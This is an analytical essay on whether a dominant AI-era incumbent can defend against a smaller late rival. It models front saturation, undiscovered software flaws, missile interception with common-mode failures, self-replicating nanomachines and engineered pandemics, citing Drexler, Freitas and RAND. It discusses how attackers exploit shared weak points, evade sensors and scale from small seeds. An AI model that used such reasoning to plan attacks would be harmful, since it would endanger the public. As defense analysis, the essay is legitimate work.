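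Even a thousandfold lead isn't enough to defend a front of 10,000 points. An incumbent with 1,000 units spread evenly across the front has only a tenth of a unit at each point. A rival that sends its one unit to a single point loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through, the same as on the ten-point front when each side has one unit.

The ratio stops mattering once the defender saturates the front, which takes N × M/B units, where N is the number of points and M is the largest useful force at one point. With 1,000 points, M = 1 and B = 2, that is 500 units. An incumbent with that many units is safe however large the rival's army grows, provided it has counted the points correctly.

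### The last one percent of software flaws

Suppose a system contains 10,000 flaws, and a rival searches with a hundredth or a thousandth of the defender's effort. The usable flaws it can expect are:

| Share of flaws the defender finds | Rival with 1/100 of the effort | Rival with 1/1,000 of the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
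| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the defender has found 9,900 flaws and the stronger of the two rivals has found 99, of which about one is usable. The chance that this rival has at least one usable flaw is 63 percent. So a defender that has found 99 percent of the flaws and searches a hundred times as hard as its rival is still more likely than not to be open to attack.

In the model, the defender can finish the search with only 1 percent more effort, but real searches probably slow down long before they are complete. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of AI model and search software on one program. Together, the combinations found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found 60.4 percent of these in two runs, and 14.3 percent were each found by only one model. If the program had flaws that no model found,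 the best combination's true coverage was below 60.4 percent.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 real flaws that AI had already discovered. Forty runs together found 84 of them. Variety helped more than repetition: twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of the best single model found 65 for $128. A rival with cheap but unfamiliar tools might therefore find something that the incumbent's expensive ones had missed. (The 11 flaws that all forty runs missed are presumably hard to find, though, so a rival shouldn't expect to come across them at the average rate.)

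### A hundred interceptors for every missile

A large lead is much more comfortable in the missile formula. If each interceptor works 80 percent of the time and every surviving missile hits, holding the expected number of hits to one takes:

| Missiles | Interceptors | Interceptors per missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 286 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 4,292 | 4.3 |

(The formula allows fractions of an interceptor. With whole ones, the totals are 17, 294 and 4,469.)

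Each tenfold increase in missiles adds only about 1.4 interceptors per missile to what the defender needs. A defender with ten interceptors for every missile lets through about one missile in ten million. With a hundred for every missile, the chance that a given missile gets through is about 1 in 10⁷⁰.

The conclusion barely changes if the interceptors are unreliable. Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) puts the success rate of American Patriot interceptors in the 1991 Gulf War at 9 to 25 percent, and possibly lower. At 9 percent, a defender with a hundredfold lead could still expect 0.08 hits from an attack by 1,000 missiles.

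### When every interceptor fails for the same reason

A chance of 1 in 10⁷⁰ isn't believable for any real defense. It requires a hundred interceptors to fail for a hundred unrelated reasons, when in practice a single common-mode failure could be enough. Suppose that with probability c the whole defense fails together, and that otherwise the interceptors fail independently as before. The expected number of hits becomes

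E[S] = Q × A × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − P)^(D/A)]

If c is 1 percent and the rival fires 100 missiles, with the same P and Q as above, an incumbent with 300 interceptors can expect 1.8 hits. With either 1,000 or 10,000 interceptors, it can expect 1.0. Adding interceptors shrinks the second term in the brackets toward zero and leaves c × Q × A, which doesn't depend on D. The rival needs 100 missiles for one expected hit whether the incumbent has a thousand interceptors or a billion, so ratio-for-success rises without limit as the incumbent keeps building.

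Wilkening's model has the same structure, but with a separate chance of failure for each warhead. If a radar fails to track one warhead, for example, every interceptor meant for it is wasted. Wilkening sets a goal of an 80 percent chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack. If the defense detects, tracks and correctly identifies each warhead with a probability below 0.978, it can't reach that goal with any number of interceptors. By the same formula, the threshold for 100 warheads is 0.998.

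The two versions give the same average number of hits but very different risks. With 100 missiles and a defense that fails 1 percent of the time, separate failures produce a 63 percent chance of at least one hit and very rarely let through more than four. A shared failure produces a 99 percent chance of no hits and a 1 percent chance of 100. An incumbent might well fear one risk much more than the other.

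Shared faults can also stay hidden for a long time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes an American interceptor test failure reportedly caused by a battery problem. Every interceptor of both types then in service apparently had the same problem, but it hadn't appeared in earlier, less demanding tests.

An attacker can try to cause a common failure on purpose, and sensors are the obvious target. The American Physical Society calculates that a one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 km up would leave a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 km across. The long-range radars the American system uses for tracking couldn't follow objects in or behind the cloud. The society considers such an attack within North Korea's reach.

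Ordinary weapons can have some of the same effects. In the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026, Iran damaged at least a dozen radars and satellite terminals, according to *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. The commentary warns that defenders with less radar coverage may use 10 or 11 interceptors on one missile. In Breaking Defense's *Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’* (2026), the missile-defense analyst Tom Karako ranks the radar strikes among the most significant of the war. The strikes made defense less efficient but did not cause it to collapse, so they are evidence of a shared weak point, not of a large c.

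### Can the defender make its failures independent?

The natural remedy is a second defense that doesn't share parts with the first. Wilkening calculates that two layers, each able to stop 97 percent of warheads, would together stop about 99.9 percent, enough for a 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100. But the calculation assumes almost nothing can disable both layers at once, and Wilkening notes that there are few ways to test that under realistic wartime conditions.

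The assumption that layers fail independently matters a lot. If each of two layers has a 1 percent chance of failing completely, and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01 percent of the time. If the second layer fails half the time when the first one does, both fail 0.5 percent of the time, which is fifty times as often.

An incumbent AI might find it especially hard to keep its layers independent, because it would be tempted to run them all with copies of the same system. Using different AI models would only partly solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models made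 their failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and estimated from their outputs how differently they produced text. Groups chosen for this difference agreed on the same wrong answer less often than equally capable groups. All of this evidence comes from models answering questions or writing software, so it gives little indication of how large c would be for a working air defense. But it does suggest that an incumbent shouldn't calculate its safety by multiplying small failure rates together.

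### Routes that nobody is defending

A rival can also avoid the defense altogether, which Wilkening calls circumvention. The American Physical Society lists several Russian weapons meant to counter American missile defenses, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. An interceptor that hits warheads in space cannot stop Poseidon, so P = 0 and the missile formula gives Q × A hits for any number of interceptors.

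Looking for an undefended route is much like looking for a software flaw. If a rival can seriously investigate 100 possible routes and the incumbent has left 1 percent of them open, the rival can expect to find one open route. The incumbent can investigate far more routes, but it doesn't know how many there are, so it can't tell whether it has covered 99 percent of them or half.

Defenders know about some routes of attack but neglect them, and these may suit a rival with old technology. Karako thought that most of what got past the defenses in the Iran war was long-range drones, not ballistic missiles. In his view, this happened because American forces had taken control of the air for granted and neglected short-range air defense for years.

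### How prices shrink a lead

A richer defender can lose much of its financial advantage when its weapons are expensive, as with interceptors in orbit. Bloomberg's *Iran's Missile Math* describes $20,000 Iranian drones facing $4 million Patriot interceptors, which cost 200 times as much.

Suppose a rival spends $20 million on 1,000 of these drones, and each interceptor again works 80 percent of the time. An incumbent that spends 1,000 times as much can buy five interceptors for every drone, and the expected number of hits is 0.3. Spending 100 times as much doesn't make the incumbent safe at these prices, because it buys only one interceptor for every two drones. The 500 drones that face no interceptor all get through, along with 100 of the others, for a total of 600 hits.

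The price ratio depends on what the defender chooses to fire. RUSI's commentary estimates that in the first 16 days of the war, the United States and its partners spent at least $19 billion on missile interceptors and around $25 million on the about 509,500 gun rounds they fired. Guns have a short range and can't replace interceptors against ballistic missiles, but every drone they stop saves an expensive missile. Karako makes a similar case for small interceptor drones that are already in service. He also argues that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the value of what it protects, though he accepts that the defender must still be able to afford it.

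Interceptors also take time to produce once they are funded. RUSI's commentary estimated that Israel would probably use up its Arrow interceptors by the end of March, and that the United States was a month or less from running out of interceptors for THAAD, one of its main missile defenses. By then, Iran's attacks had fallen by 80 to 90 percent from their peak, but it was still launching an average of 33 missiles and 94 drones a day.

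*Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from CSIS, the Washington think tank where Karako works, reports that this "lingering launch capacity" continued to damage energy facilities, even though some Gulf states claimed to intercept 80 to 90 percent of attacks. Despite the damage, the American campaign was still striking 300 to 500 targets a day. RUSI's commentary suggests that the shortage of munitions might explain why President Trump was already talking about winding the war down.

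### Fewer resources and worse technology

So far the rival has had less of everything than the incumbent, but equally good technology. A late rival may also have worse technology, so that each unit of A achieves less. At a front, the incumbent's newer defensive weapons raise B. If each defender can stop 20 attackers instead of 2, the incumbent needs only 50 times the rival's force to hold 1,000 points, rather than 500 times. With missiles, the rival's older technology can raise P, because its missiles are easier to intercept, or lower Q, because they are less likely to hit. In the search for software flaws, the rival finds fewer flaws for the same effort.

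*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the software gap can be. Seven AI models searched twelve core parts of Windows, each with the same limit on how much text it could produce. The best model found 116 different flaws. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, found 13 to 19 each, about a ninth to a sixth as many.

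If the only effect of worse tools is to find fewer flaws for the same effort, a rival's disadvantages in effort and tools multiply. A rival with a hundredth of the effort and an eighth of the productivity is in the same position as one with an 800th of the effort and equal tools. Against a defender that has found 99 percent of 10,000 flaws, it can expect to find 0.12 usable flaws, compared with one if it had the same hundredth of the effort but equal tools.

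But Kim and colleagues' results also show why a technology gap differs from other resource gaps. The weaker tools did well on cost, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the open-weight models, had the lowest cost per flaw of all seven. But in the last third of its budget it found only two more flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 43, nearly twice as many as in the middle third. A model that missed a flaw had often looked in the right place. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown flaw, another model had already inspected the same piece of code and never reported a flaw there. A rival with old tools may therefore reach a limit that more money won't raise.

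If the incumbent still has the rival's old tools, or can copy them, it can also run them on its own systems and repair whatever they find. One run wouldn't be enough, since luck plays a large part. In *HoF-Bench*, a single run found on average only 68 percent of what four runs of the same model found. But an incumbent can do many runs. If each run has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is about 0.003 percent. To find flaws the incumbent had missed, the rival would then need different tools, not just older ones.

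Old technology is less of a handicap for the attacker when a common-mode failure stops every interceptor from working. A missile that is easy to intercept then does as well as a sophisticated one, which is why P doesn't appear in c × Q × A. Poor workmanship can even help the attacker. According to Wilkening, Iraq's badly designed missiles shed fragments and swerved unintentionally in 1991, which undermined the Patriot defense.

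A small arsenal still limits the expected damage, which remains proportional to A, the number of weapons the attacker has. If the defense has a 1 percent chance of failing completely, a rival with ten missiles can expect an average of only 0.1 hits. All three formulas treat A as fixed once the fighting starts, which is wrong for a weapon that can copy itself.

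## Self-replicating machines: attacks that grow from a small seed

With ten missiles, a rival can expect at most ten hits. With one replicator, a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from materials around it, a rival has two after one doubling, about 1,000 after ten and about a million after twenty. If the rival starts with a mass A₀ that doubles every T, then after time t it has

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(t/T)

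until something stops the growth. The starting amount hardly matters. A rival that begins with a thousandth as much needs only ten more doublings to reach the same mass, whereas a rival with a thousandth as many missiles does a thousandth of the damage at best. What a small rival needs is time.

### Drexler's weapon and his shield

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler made the best-known case for fearing self-replicating machines. He imagined assemblers, machines of molecular size that could build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. Evolution has limited living things to a narrow set of materials and mechanisms, so Drexler expected engineered replicators to outcompete them. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a danger known as the gray goo problem.

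Drexler had deliberate attacks in mind as well as accidents. States could use programmable replicators for a kind of germ warfare. Devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take large amounts of special hardware and rare isotopes, while doing so with replicators would take "only a single speck made of ordinary elements."

Drexler expected attackers to have the advantage at first. A dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The defense would also need assemblers, so there would be a period when the weapon was possible but the defense didn't yet exist.

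Drexler's remedy was the active shield, an automated defense made of tiny machines that would hunt down hostile replicators much as white blood cells hunt germs. Engineers would develop it by testing attacking and defending designs against each other in sealed laboratories. Drexler thought shields could work because immune systems have held off molecular replicators through a billion-year arms race, and because a defender on home ground has prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge. But immune systems often fail, and species survive those failures because they have many members. A shield that failed could lose the only planet it protects.

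Drexler's scenario is close to that of the incumbent and the late rival. He expected the first power with assemblers to gain an overwhelming lead and probably to use it to stop anyone from catching up. Its shields would then face only attacks built from whatever an enemy could gather in secret. If its automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, it would also gain a million years of design work in a single year. This design advantage seems more solid than the limit on enemy resources, since replication makes a small secret stockpile dangerous.

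### Freitas's limits

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000) worked out how fast replicators could consume the biosphere ("ecophagy" means eating the ecosystem). He estimated that the smallest replicator able to live on biological matter would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and take about 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

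Living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg in total, and its carbon would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. If nothing interferes, one replicator would grow to that mass in

100 seconds × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. This assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is ready. If a machine has to be complete before it can start copying, the population doubles every 100 seconds and needs 109 doublings, which take three hours. Starting with a whole gram of replicators, about 600 trillion times as much, would save only 82 minutes.

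Freitas then looked for things that would slow this down. Replicators drifting at average wind speed would need about a month to spread around the world from one place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced starting points.

Chemistry is also a weak limit. If the machines need more of some element than their surroundings contain, they have to wait for it. In the designs Freitas considered, the scarcest element could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, which would stretch a two-hour copying time to about three and a half days.

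Energy matters more because it determines what replicators can consume. Ordinary rock contains far too little usable energy to power them. Living matter provides both carbon and fuel, and on land it holds about ten times as much energy per square meter as bright sunshine delivers in an eight-hour day. Even so, the fuel might run out before the replicators use all the carbon.

Waste heat sets the tightest limit on how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. If they convert the last of the biosphere too quickly, the Earth's surface gets hot enough to boil or burn the material they feed on. The final doubling has to take at least 12 days to keep the average temperature below boiling. Keeping warming to about 4°C, which Freitas took as roughly the threshold for immediate detection, would stretch the whole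 process to about 20 months, so faster replicators would be easier to notice.

These long times apply only to the end of the process. In one of Freitas's examples, replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds. Starting from a single machine, they reach a total mass of 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of all living matter, in less than three hours. They then hit the heat limit and need about seven more months to finish.

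Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would give early warning in every scenario he examined, but his figures for airborne replicators powered by sunlight are less reassuring. The replicators would go from 1 percent of the amount needed to block out the sun to all of it in about 3.5 hours. The cleaning machines he proposes would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, though he suggests that other designs could be much faster. Sensors a million times as sensitive, which could detect the replicators at a hundred-millionth of their final mass rather than a hundredth, would only extend the warning from 3.5 hours to 14.

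### Spread-out seeds and delayed heat

The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the calculations but questioned the conclusion. The 20-month figure applies only if the replicators stay inconspicuous until the end, and Finney pointed out that people would notice the loss of New York directly, without needing to measure the global temperature. He also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high, since plants need only 38 by Freitas's own estimate. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven-month figure falls to about three weeks.

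Finney also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defense as fairly easy. One of the defenses Freitas describes would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney considered this among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, even though it was meant to stop replicators less efficient than grass.

The next day, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney considered replicators that somebody had spread very widely before they started to grow. No single site would stand out. By the time the world had warmed by 4°C, the replicators would need to increase their heat output only about 70-fold to bring the surface to boiling point. That would take six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes. Finney assumes that the surface warms as soon as the heat output rises, which it wouldn't. But if warming depends on the total heat released, going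 from 4°C of warming to boiling takes four or five doublings, so his conclusion still holds.

Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned the heat limit. Replicators might move heat away from the places where they were growing, or delay the work that releases most of it. They could also destroy living matter without converting it into copies. McCluskey estimated that if they converted a tenth of it and disabled the rest, the destruction could spread ten times as fast as Freitas's analysis suggests.

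This objection matters most for deterrence, because a late rival can do unacceptable damage without consuming the biosphere. By Freitas's formula, replicators that kept global warming to 4°C could still convert a thousandth of all living matter, or about 5 billion tonnes, in around 14 hours.

Robert Bradbury (2000), replying in the same discussion, argued that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots. Bradbury wrote that satellites checking each place every few hours or days would catch a release in time to send defenses, or perhaps to destroy the spot with large lasers in space. Finney didn't see how beams could deal with billions of sites at once. Another participant objected that growth couldn't be so uniform, because deserts, polar regions and much of the ocean have too little living matter or energy. The reply was that an attacker could aim for the richer regions.

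Eugene Leitl (2000), also in that discussion, added that satellites might miss some hot spots and that replicators could spread undetected. He thought the defender would need sensors and defensive machines all over the landscape. Bradbury accepted that much depends on whether the replicators arise naturally or somebody designs them to avoid detection. His satellites could plausibly deal with an accident, but a rival who built replicators later would design them to evade the satellites.

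### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built anything like these machines, although the basic logic is old. The mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that can build any other machine from instructions and can also copy the instructions, so it reproduces if someone gives it a description of itself. Building such a machine is much harder, and *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) still describes a physical self-reproducing entity as a research goal.

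The self-replicating machines demonstrated so far have relied on ready-made parts. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions wooden blocks that link up into copies of a chain and model trains that assemble copies of themselves on a track. *Robotic Budding* (2026), a paper on physical self-reproduction in robots, cites several later examples. In 2005, a robot made of identical cubes built a copy of itself from cubes its designers supplied. In 2021, clumps of frog cells pushed loose cells together into new clumps. None of these systems could copy itself from materials it found outdoors.

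The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), listed what a free-living replicator would have to do. It would have to move, protect itself, carry its own blueprints, break down raw materials and build copies, all within one tiny device. The Center saw essentially no military value in such a device but thought it could be used for blackmail. A late rival would use it in roughly that way.

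Some scientists doubt that self-replicating nanomachines are possible. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that basic physical principles rule out Drexler's assemblers. Drexler himself wrote in 2004 that free-living replicators would be very difficult to make, and that there was little incentive to try. By then he was more worried about ordinary weapons made in highly productive nanotechnology factories.

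A group of factories that can build more factories is also a replicator, though a much slower and more visible one. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on AI and manufacturing, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. The essay tentatively estimates that with plenty of AI labor and today's physical technology, self-replicating robots could double in about a year. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast, discusses the case for doubling every week. In a comment on the essay, a reader noted that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. So there is a living precedent for one doubling a day, but none for one every 100 seconds. (The replicators that already work well are all living things, from brewer's yeast to pathogens.)

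### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the incumbent has R times the rival's strength and does nothing while the rival doubles. The rival catches up after log₂(R) doublings:

| Incumbent's lead | Doublings | One a year | One a week | One a day | One every 100 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 10 weeks | 10 days | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 years | 20 weeks | 20 days | 33 minutes |
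| 1 billion | 30 | 30 years | 30 weeks | 30 days | 50 minutes |

An incumbent that increases its lead from a thousandfold to a millionfold needs a thousand times the resources, but only doubles the time before a self-replicating attacker catches up. The attacker's doubling time matters far more than the size of the lead. A millionfold lead lasts about 20 years against factories that double every year, but only about half an hour against machines that double every 100 seconds, which is too little to be of much use.

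A real incumbent would respond at some point. If its own machines can double as fast as the rival's, the gap stops closing once they start, so the delay before they start determines how much the gap closes. During a delay of L, the rival's force grows by a factor of 2^(L/T), and ratio-for-success rises by the same factor. In the invasion model, for example, the defender needed 500 times the attacker's force to hold 1,000 points. If the attacker first gets ten days of unopposed daily doubling, the defender needs 512,000 times the force the attacker started with, unless it has already saturated the front.

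*Nanotechnology and International Security* applies the same arithmetic to an arms race between states, where each generation of replicators that one side loses puts it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage.

Since the rival's gain depends only on L/T, progress that halves both the delay L and the doubling time T leaves it unchanged. If progress halves only the doubling time, ten doublings become twenty, and the gain rises from a thousandfold to a millionfold. This could easily happen if the response includes steps that don't speed up, such as getting human approval or moving equipment across an ocean. A satellite that checks each place every three hours is more than adequate against a replicator that doubles daily, but one that doubles every 100 seconds would get 108 doublings between checks, almost as many as Freitas's single machine needs to consume the biosphere.

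The defender must also be able to destroy replicators faster than they multiply. Freitas gives a condition for defending machines that don't replicate themselves. To keep the attackers' numbers from rising, the defenders need a mass of at least

(time to find and destroy one replicator / replication time) × mass of the attackers

If a defender takes 10 seconds to find and destroy an attacking machine, and an attacker takes 100 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. If the attackers are so well hidden that finding and destroying one takes 1,000 seconds, the defenders need ten times the attackers' mass. The defenders also have to be in the right place. An incumbent with a millionfold lead that spreads its defenses evenly over a million sites has no advantage at the site where the rival starts.

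A late rival with older technology would probably have slower replicators. If the incumbent's replicators double every day and the rival's double every two days, the rival falls further behind for as long as both can keep growing. But the incumbent stops growing when it runs out of materials or energy. After that, even a slow rival could gain on it, as long as the rival can still find materials and energy.

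### An incumbent that already fills the space

A small seed of self-replicating machines might be unable to grow if the incumbent's machines already occupy all the useful materials and energy, because it would have nothing free to grow on. This looks like defensive saturation.

But the biosphere also occupies the materials and energy it lives on. Plants already hold much of the carbon at the Earth's surface and cover most of its fertile land, which makes them a resource in Freitas's scenario, where replicators would mine living things for carbon and energy. An incumbent's mines, solar panels and computers could be an even richer source. Saturation protects an incumbent only if its machines in each place can recognize a replicator and destroy it before it copies itself. This condition is local defense superiority in the general model.

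An incumbent might well achieve both. Freitas lists three advantages for defenders with equal technology: they can prepare in advance, they can concentrate on fighting while the attackers also have to copy themselves, and destroying a complex machine is generally easier than building one. Once the attackers stop copying and turn to destruction, he thinks only the first advantage fully remains. Complete coverage would also require fairly modest resources. He calculates that inspecting every plant and animal cell once a year would take about 1,000 cubic meters of tiny machines and 10 gigawatts of power, about 0.1 percent of humanity's power use at the time. This system would find a milligram of hostile replicators in a redwood tree in about a tenth of a second.

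If the incumbent can destroy seeds everywhere before they make a single copy, the rival's growth formula no longer applies, because a seed destroyed that early never doubles, however short its doubling time.

The shield would be a serious risk too. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, said a shield against replicators appeared "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. It would also be open to common-mode failure. If all the defending machines run the same design, a replicator that gets past one can get past them all, and may then be able to use them as raw material. Drexler's general advice on reliability, to combine parts with independent designs, would help here.

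The incumbent also has to cover every place where a seed could grow, including places it has no other use for. Freitas thought replicators might feed on carbon in the deep sea, and estimated that temperature sensors would detect them there only once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total. An incumbent that covered every continent and ocean could still leave the asteroids open to a rival's self-replicating probes.

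## Engineered pathogens: who is vulnerable and whether defense can catch up

Pathogens are replicators that already exist. Garfinkel and Dafoe named pathogen attacks as a case for future work but did not test them against their four conditions for OD-scaling. Whether the attacks meet those conditions depends on the kind of defense, because a vaccine and an air filter protect different attack surfaces.

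For vaccines and drugs, the attack surface is the set of possible pathogens. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), which summarizes work at the research organization RAND, cites more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible engineered variants. Most vaccines work against only one pathogen or a few, so covering the whole attack surface looks hopeless.

The surface that clean air and protective equipment must defend is every occasion when one person could infect another. It is very large, but it doesn't grow when somebody designs a new pathogen.

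Either kind of defense can be locally superior, since a person with a good vaccine or respirator is hard to infect, but gaps remain wherever people lack protection. Aggregative success works differently here than in a ground invasion because a single infection, unlike a single soldier who gets through the line, does the attacker little good unless the disease spreads.

### The reproduction number

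Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If R is 3 and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to 3 new cases on day 5, 9 on day 10 and about 531,000 on day 60.

To keep an outbreak from growing, the defender has to prevent at least 1 − 1/R of infections, where R is the average number of people each case infects. That share is two-thirds if R is 3 and 93 percent if R is 15, roughly the R value for measles. Once defenses bring R below 1, each case an attacker introduces leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself, or 2 cases if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. Partial coverage can therefore contain an outbreak, although a national average may hide a town where few people have protection and R is still 2.

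Early detection matters too. Suppose the outbreak above starts with one case, and the defender cuts R as soon as it notices. The total number of infections is:

| Detection | R falls to 0.8 | R falls to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 40 | 36,000 | 14,000 |
| Day 30 | 4,000 | 1,600 |

Detecting the outbreak ten days sooner cuts the total to a ninth, which is a larger reduction than the defender gets by halving transmission again. But if the defender's measures only bring R down to 1.2, the outbreak keeps growing, and starting them ten days earlier only delays it by about 50 days.

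As with self-replicating machines, the starting amount matters little. Over 12 rounds of transmission, a 10 percent cut in R, the average number of people each case infects, reduces infections in the final round by 72 percent, which more than offsets a doubling of the initial infections. An attacker who could raise R by 10 percent would roughly triple infections in the final round. Skill therefore matters more than quantity, which favors a small but capable rival.

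### Why a vaccine may come too late

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a 2025 RAND report by Patel, Milton and colleagues, examines what it would take to keep the United States running through a near-worst-case outbreak. They assume that everyone who catches the disease dies, though they aren't confident that such a pathogen is biologically plausible. They also assume a near-perfect response, with full public compliance.

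The report estimates that about 16 million vital workers keep food, water, power and other essential services going. In its fast scenario, infections double every 3.43 days, the estimated rate in China's Hubei province just after the lockdowns of January 2020. Starting from one infected worker, half of them are infected after

3.43 days × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

A vaccine for the whole population would arrive 130 days after the first death if the United States met its official goal of developing a candidate vaccine within 100 days and producing enough doses 30 days later. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization, and some diseases have no effective vaccine after decades of work.

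By the same formula, starting with 1,000 infected workers would bring the halfway point forward only to about day 44. Slowing the doubling time to 5.7 days would delay it until the vaccine was ready. (The formula treats growth as constant, although real outbreaks slow down as fewer people remain to infect.)

According to War on the Rocks (2026), scientists can design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. Most of the delay comes from testing, manufacturing and distribution, so faster design would not close much of the gap. Repairs have similarly slowed defenders in software.

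The defender has one advantage against a pathogen that it lacked against Freitas's machines. An infected person takes time to become infectious, so an epidemic can't double every 100 seconds, and any time the defender saves on its response helps.

### Respirators and clean air

Defenses that don't depend on identifying the pathogen can be ready in advance. *The four pillars*, an essay on countering catastrophic biological risks, proposes protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilization, early warning that works for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. Only the medical countermeasures require someone to study the new disease first.

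Patel and colleagues calculated how much protection vital workers would need in high-risk workplaces. Their condition is

Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

where Pᵢ is the factor by which a respirator reduces what its wearer breathes in, Pₒ is the factor by which it reduces what an infected wearer breathes out, and λ is the rate at which ventilation, filters or disinfection clear the air. Some reusable rubber respirators achieve a Pᵢ of about 200. If a version that also filters exhaled air achieves the same for Pₒ, the two factors multiply to 40,000, and λ needs to be only 2.5 air changes per hour. If infected workers wore no respirators, λ would have to be 500.

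Sixteen million respirators would cost $400 million to $800 million, and 10 million portable air filters would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The total, roughly $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion excluding storage and replacement, is far more than an attack might cost, since *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* suggests that making a pathogen might take hundreds of thousands of dollars. But unlike an interceptor, which stops at most one missile, the equipment protects against many pathogens, so the cost ratio improves for the defender with every further attack.

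In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), Patel and colleagues found that vital sectors would need far more respirators of sufficient quality than the United States has stockpiled, and they expect the same of most other countries. They know of no evidence that the United States has enough protective equipment. Stockpiled equipment must also be distributed before it can protect anyone.

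Some defenses could run all the time, even before anyone notices an outbreak. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) says that overhead lamps emitting a germ-killing form of ultraviolet light can remove more than 90 percent of airborne and surface pathogens within seconds, and that the light appears to be harmless to people. If such lamps prevented 90 percent of infections in the places that have them, and 70 percent of infections would otherwise happen there, an R of 3 would fall to 1.11 and the outbreak would still grow. Preventing another tenth of the remaining infections would bring R just below 1.

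### Several outbreaks at once

Some people who expect advanced AI to favor attackers argue that an attacker could release two pathogens instead of one. The defender would have to prepare for every combination, so its work would grow much faster than the attacker's.

The possible need for many vaccines at once is a strong argument against relying on vaccines. Suppose scientists develop ten vaccines in parallel within 100 days, but the same factories have to make them one after another at 30 days each. The last vaccine would be ready on day 400, rather than on day 130 if all ten could be made at the same time. Hospitals and laboratories would come under similar strain.

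The extra outbreaks have less effect on how quickly the disaster unfolds. If ten pathogens each start with one infected worker and infections double every 3.43 days, half of the vital workers are infected by about day 67, instead of day 79 with a single pathogen.

Multiple pathogens also matter less to defenses that work on all airborne pathogens. If those defenses hold R at 0.5 for each of ten pathogens, and each starts with one case, the ten pathogens cause an average of 20 infections in total. Where the pathogens are already widespread, workers face a higher combined risk. If there are ten, each as common as the original one, workers need ten times the protection to keep the expected number of infectious doses they inhale the same. That is demanding, but it doesn't require ten separate defenses. In the RAND example, tenfold protection means 25 air changes per hour instead of 2.5, or respirators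 that are about three times as good at filtering both inhaled and exhaled air.

The argument is somewhat stronger if the diseases spread by different routes, since air filters don't clean water or food. The defender then needs a defense for each route, but there are far fewer routes than possible pathogens. So the claim that costs must rise steeply is wrong for general defenses, if they are in place and people keep using them.

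### Seeing an outbreak in time

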